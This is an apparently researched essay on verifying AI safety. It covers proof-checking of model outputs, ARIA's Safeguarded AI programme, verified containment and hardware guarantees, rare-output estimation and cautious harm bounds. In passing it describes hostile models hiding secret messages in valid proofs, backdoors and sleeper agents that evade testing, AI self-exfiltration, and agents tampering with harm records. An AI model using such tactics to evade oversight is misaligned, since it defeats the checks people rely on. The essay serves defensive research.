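The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding both the divisor and the proof. Learning to prove answers was much harder than learning to give them, and the training with rewards took over a month on one graphics processor. With the best model, a user who accepted only answers with valid proofs would lose 4 per cent of the answers. The user would never accept a wrong answer, even if someone had planted a backdoor in the model, provided *V* was correct and ran on a trustworthy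 computer.

For harder problems, *V* may have to use randomness to check an answer faster than it could compute one. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and gives *C* as the result. *V* can choose a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute *AB* the ordinary way, and it detects a wrong *C* at least half the time. After 40 repetitions with new random lists, a wrong *C* has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing. The error *s* has to be this small because a hostile model may get many attempts. If *s* were one in a thousand, a thousand attempts could give the model a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

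*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies a more general version of this approach to AI safety. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, an honest prover needs only a reasonable amount of computation, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. The proof remains sound even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

These methods depend on a mathematical definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one that would let *V* check whether a loan decision was wise or a summary was honest. A bank could ask for proof that a decision follows its written lending rules, but an ordinary program might then be able to make the decision without the model. Amit and colleagues' method also requires a separate model for each task, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that it relies on hand-crafted verifiers. A trained verifier could cover more tasks, but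 soundness would then depend on another opaque network.

A correct proof can also carry a hidden message. For 212 and 159, the numbers 4 and −5 work as well as 1 and −1, because 4 · 212 − 5 · 159 is also 53, and there are infinitely many other pairs. A hostile model could encode a secret in its choice of pair. *V* should therefore discard the proof after checking it and pass on only the answer, which can't hide a message this way because two numbers have only one greatest common divisor.

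## What research would extend the guarantees, and where does it stand?

The first need is better specifications, because deception and loss of control, unlike a greatest common divisor, have no exact definition. The next is proofs that take less effort, because a specification protects nobody if proving that a system meets it takes too much work. Easier proofs would also make complete mediation more realistic, since routing every outside effect through verified software requires proofs about operating systems, networks and other components that together are far larger than seL4. The last is models built for verification. A proof about a language model would need a specification of good behaviour and much more powerful proof methods, and engineers would still have to ensure that the verified model was the one running.

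### ARIA's original plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on several of these needs through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme, and Ammann now directs it.

In its original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper". In terms of the guaranteed safe AI framework, a gatekeeper would check an AI system's output against a world model and a specification, and release it only with a proven bound on the risk. A grid operator, for example, might receive a plan for running its generators and a bound on the chance of a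 blackout, but no access to a general chatbot.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this required, but cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without ARIA's money. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

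ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects in physical industries. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and Ammann's team concluded that this assumption had proved wrong. That weakened the case for a gatekeeper, since people have less reason to accept one if they can get the same abilities from an ordinary chatbot.

In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She judges that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, and makes cybersecurity the first application.

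### What the new tools must deliver

The tooling work has four parts. The first is a common mathematical language for models, specifications and certificates. A power grid combines continuous physics, step-by-step software, random demand and perhaps a neural network, and engineers now describe each in a different formalism. Ammann wants one language to express and connect them all, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, the basis of modern databases. The language must also be able to express a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

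The second part is infrastructure for AI agents that write proofs. Today's proof assistants suit people editing text files. The new system would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, let many agents work on their own copies in parallel, and accept some changes only with a valid proof. It would also store certificates for neural controllers, along with the counterexamples that ruled out earlier candidates. Ammann wants proof checking to run in parallel, close to the language model, so that a small central checker does not slow the agents down. But a fast parallel checker is likely to contain more code than a small one, and people have to trust all of that code.

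The third part helps people write and audit specifications. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such tools might have helped the xv6 researchers spot the flawed assumption in their crash theorem sooner.

The fourth part concerns institutions, including ways for the people a system affects to deliberate about acceptable risks and ways for a regulator to rely on a company's proof. The regulator needs to know that the proof is about the system in use, but the company may not want to reveal its code. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they would let the company convince the regulator that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

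These parts do fairly well on specifications and on reducing the work that proofs take. They help less with harms that nobody can define, because people still wouldn't know what to write in a more expressive language.

### Projects so far

One of the programme's early projects, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. According to Ammann's team, the project's researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, identified promising uses and began working with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it has not yet produced a guarantee about a working system.

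The cybersecurity work resembles DARPA's HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive. Ammann's programme is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of its first call, which closed on 1 July 2026.

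Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. A firewall that provably rejects unauthorised messages would protect them from human and AI attackers.

One of Ammann's open questions is whether AI agents will remain steerable enough through 2030 to be useful for this work. A proof checker can reject a hostile agent's false proofs, but it can't make the agent produce useful ones. She also asks who will maintain the open-source tools after 2027.

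### What the change of course shows

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before it began, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers are technically impossible. Events supported one part of the original idea, Dalrymple's expectation that AI would become good enough to write difficult proofs. The xv6 kernel work suggests that general-purpose models reached that level without a specialised programme.

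The change does count against the strategy for getting gatekeepers adopted. It needed companies to hold back their most dangerous systems and governments to agree on an alternative while there was still time. A successful demonstration on a power grid would not have brought about either.

A verified firewall limits what anyone can do to one target, whereas a gatekeeper was supposed to limit a powerful AI system's actions in general. Even if power stations were protected, an attacker could still choose an unprotected hospital. The new plan is therefore a less ambitious safeguard against AI, but each protected target benefits immediately, even if no AI company cooperates.

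### How security experts rank formal verification

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance among AI security projects. The agenda comes mainly from the research institute RAND and the security company Irregular. Its organisers interviewed five experts and drew up a first list of projects, which a workshop of 14 experts extended and scored. Formal verification came tenth of 68, then moved up one place when the organisers merged two similar projects above it. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI came first.

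The ranking depends heavily on how the organisers converted the scores. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the organisers replaced these ratings with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. Formal verification averaged 35.2. Ten experts would produce that average if three gave it a 5, five gave it a 4 and two gave it a 3:

(3 · 100 + 5 · 10 + 2 · 1)/10 = 35.2.

If one of the experts had changed a 4 to a 5, the average would have risen to 44.2 and the project would have come fourth. If one had changed a 5 to a 4, the average would have fallen to 26.2 and the project would have come fourteenth at best. So the exact position means little, though the ranking does show that a small group of experts took formal verification seriously.

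The item the experts scored was also narrower than the final title suggests. It covered provably preventing an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of the system it runs on.

Formal verification did not reach Gekker and colleagues' top ten for cost-effectiveness, which they calculated as importance divided by the product of effort and one plus the number of existing projects. It scored 0.03, compared with 2.29 for a public collection of security guides, whose importance was only 8.75. The formula penalises any field where many groups already work, even if one more group could do something the others cannot. It also favours low-effort projects with small benefits over high-effort ones that might prevent a catastrophe.

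The organisers disclose that one author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could benefit from this recommendation. RAND told the independent reviewers about such conflicts before they assessed the paper.

### Closing the remaining routes

Most of the projects that Gekker and colleagues propose under formal verification would help with complete mediation. One is a verified network that caps how much data any process can upload. Another is a verified hypervisor (the software that lets several operating systems share one machine), so that engineers know exactly which computers can exchange information. A third is a logging system that provably records everything it should.

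These projects may be easier inside an AI company than in an ordinary data centre. A cloud provider's customers expect it not to read their traffic, but a company running its own agents can inspect everything they send. The agenda also cites TRACTOR, a DARPA programme to translate C code into Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors. Translation would remove many of the flaws an agent could use to escape, though it would not prove that a program does what its users want.

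Verified software still depends on the hardware and on whoever controls it. The owner of a data centre could replace the verified gateway with another program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making this harder by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor could enforce rules on the AI chip and sign statements about what the AI chip is doing. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

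Suppose the chip may run a model only with an approved containment layer. The guarantee processor would compare digital fingerprints of both programs with an approved list and block anything else. A customer or foreign inspector could check the processor's signed statement without visiting the building. Because the devices could authenticate one another, they could also produce joint statements about a task running on thousands of chips.

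Such a device could enforce rules about which programs run, how much computing they use and which chips exchange data, all of which are boundary properties. The trusted base would include the enclosure, the processor's own software and the people who approve the rules. An attacker who extracted even one chip's signing key without triggering the erasure could sign false statements that would appear to come from that chip.

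ARIA commissioned this design work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines designs for new chips, retrofits for existing ones, and a version that adapts the component connecting chips to the network. Engineers would still have to build the device and try to break it. The 2026 security agenda likewise lists a closely related device, a tamper-proof module for model weights, among the things the field has yet to develop.

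### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Complete mediation cannot prevent harm through permitted actions, so some guarantees would have to concern the model itself. Interval-bound training and weight-sparse transformers make networks easier to analyse, but also much less accurate or much more computationally demanding. A more modest approach is to estimate the probability of a bad output when it is too small to measure by ordinary testing.

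Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

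Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a certain output occurs once in a million ordinary inputs. It would probably never appear in 65,536 ordinary trials. If the researchers sample inputs so that it occurs one time in ten, it appears about 6,550 times. If each input that produces it is now 100,000 times more likely to be drawn than before, each appearance counts as 1/100,000, and the estimate is one in a million.

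Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the output, so it would fail against a backdoor triggered by a digital signature. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that need no such input. One splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method assumes the two parts vary independently, and it was less accurate than importance sampling.

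*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates that ranking. It used the same small models and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs. The earlier scoring had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

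Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in a billion can be the product of nine steps that each have a one in ten chance, which is easy to measure. The method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they should for a catastrophe, the recombination method did better because it usually erred by overestimating. Neither method gives a bound, because both rely on assumptions about activations that may be wrong in the rare cases that matter.

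Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on samples. They calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, starting with averages and correlations and adding finer corrections. For a network *n* neurons wide, they prove that their method needs *n* times less computation than sampling to reach a given small average error, up to a constant factor. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it was sometimes more than 100 times better than sampling for the same computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

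Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers could in principle train a network to make it smaller, which would be one way to build models that are easier to verify. So far, the theory covers only untrained networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. It also bounds the average error over many such networks, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network, least of all one trained by a hostile developer.

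Even a perfect estimate would give little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to include every input that might occur in deployment. If each of these inputs has a probability of at least *q*, and the total probability of failure is provably below *q*, then none of them fails. For prompts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, *q* can be at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and proving a bound that small amounts to proving that the model is safe on every prompt.

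### Bounding harm with a cautious predictor

Another line of research deals with uncertainty about the world. The guaranteed safe AI framework requires a specification to hold in every version of the world that the model allows, a requirement that can rule out almost any action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead use data to decide how much weight to give each version.

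Their system keeps a list of theories about how the world works and gives each a weight, which is its probability in light of the data so far. Before an agent acts, each theory predicts the chance of harm. The system multiplies each prediction by the theory's weight, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction as its bound. For example:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
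|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The products add up to 7.7 per cent, which is the average prediction. A rule that blocks actions with an average risk above 10 per cent would allow this one. The cautious system chooses theory C, treats the risk as 50 per cent and blocks the action.

The bound is valid once the true theory has the largest weight. Let *t* be the true theory and *c* the cautious choice, with weights *w* and predicted chances of harm *h*. Then

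*w*(*t*) · *h*(*t*) ≤ *w*(*c*) · *h*(*c*) ≤ *w*(*t*) · *h*(*c*).

The first step holds because *c* has the largest product, and the second because *t* has the largest weight. Dividing by *w*(*t*) gives *h*(*t*) ≤ *h*(*c*), so the true risk is no higher than the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from the same source, the true theory will have the largest weight and keep it.

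An engineer can't tell from the theorem when that point has arrived. If the true theory had a weight of only 1 per cent and predicted a 90 per cent chance of harm, the product of the two would be 0.9 per cent. The system would still choose theory C, and its bound of 50 per cent would be too low. The true theory must also be on the list, which is hard to ensure when the subject is how people and institutions respond to an AI system.

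A harder problem is that the theorem assumes the theories predict different observations. For example, two theories might predict the same behaviour from a sleeper agent in every test, while only one predicts that it will cause harm after deployment. Test data cannot change the relative weights of these theories, and the theorem excludes such pairs.

Bengio and colleagues also give bounds for observations that depend on one another, as an agent's experiences usually do, but these bounds hold only with some probability. The paper is mostly theory, with one experiment. They do not resolve how to represent harm, how to obtain data about it, or how to calculate the weights accurately enough when there are very many theories. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record, so that the data show no harm when harm has occurred.
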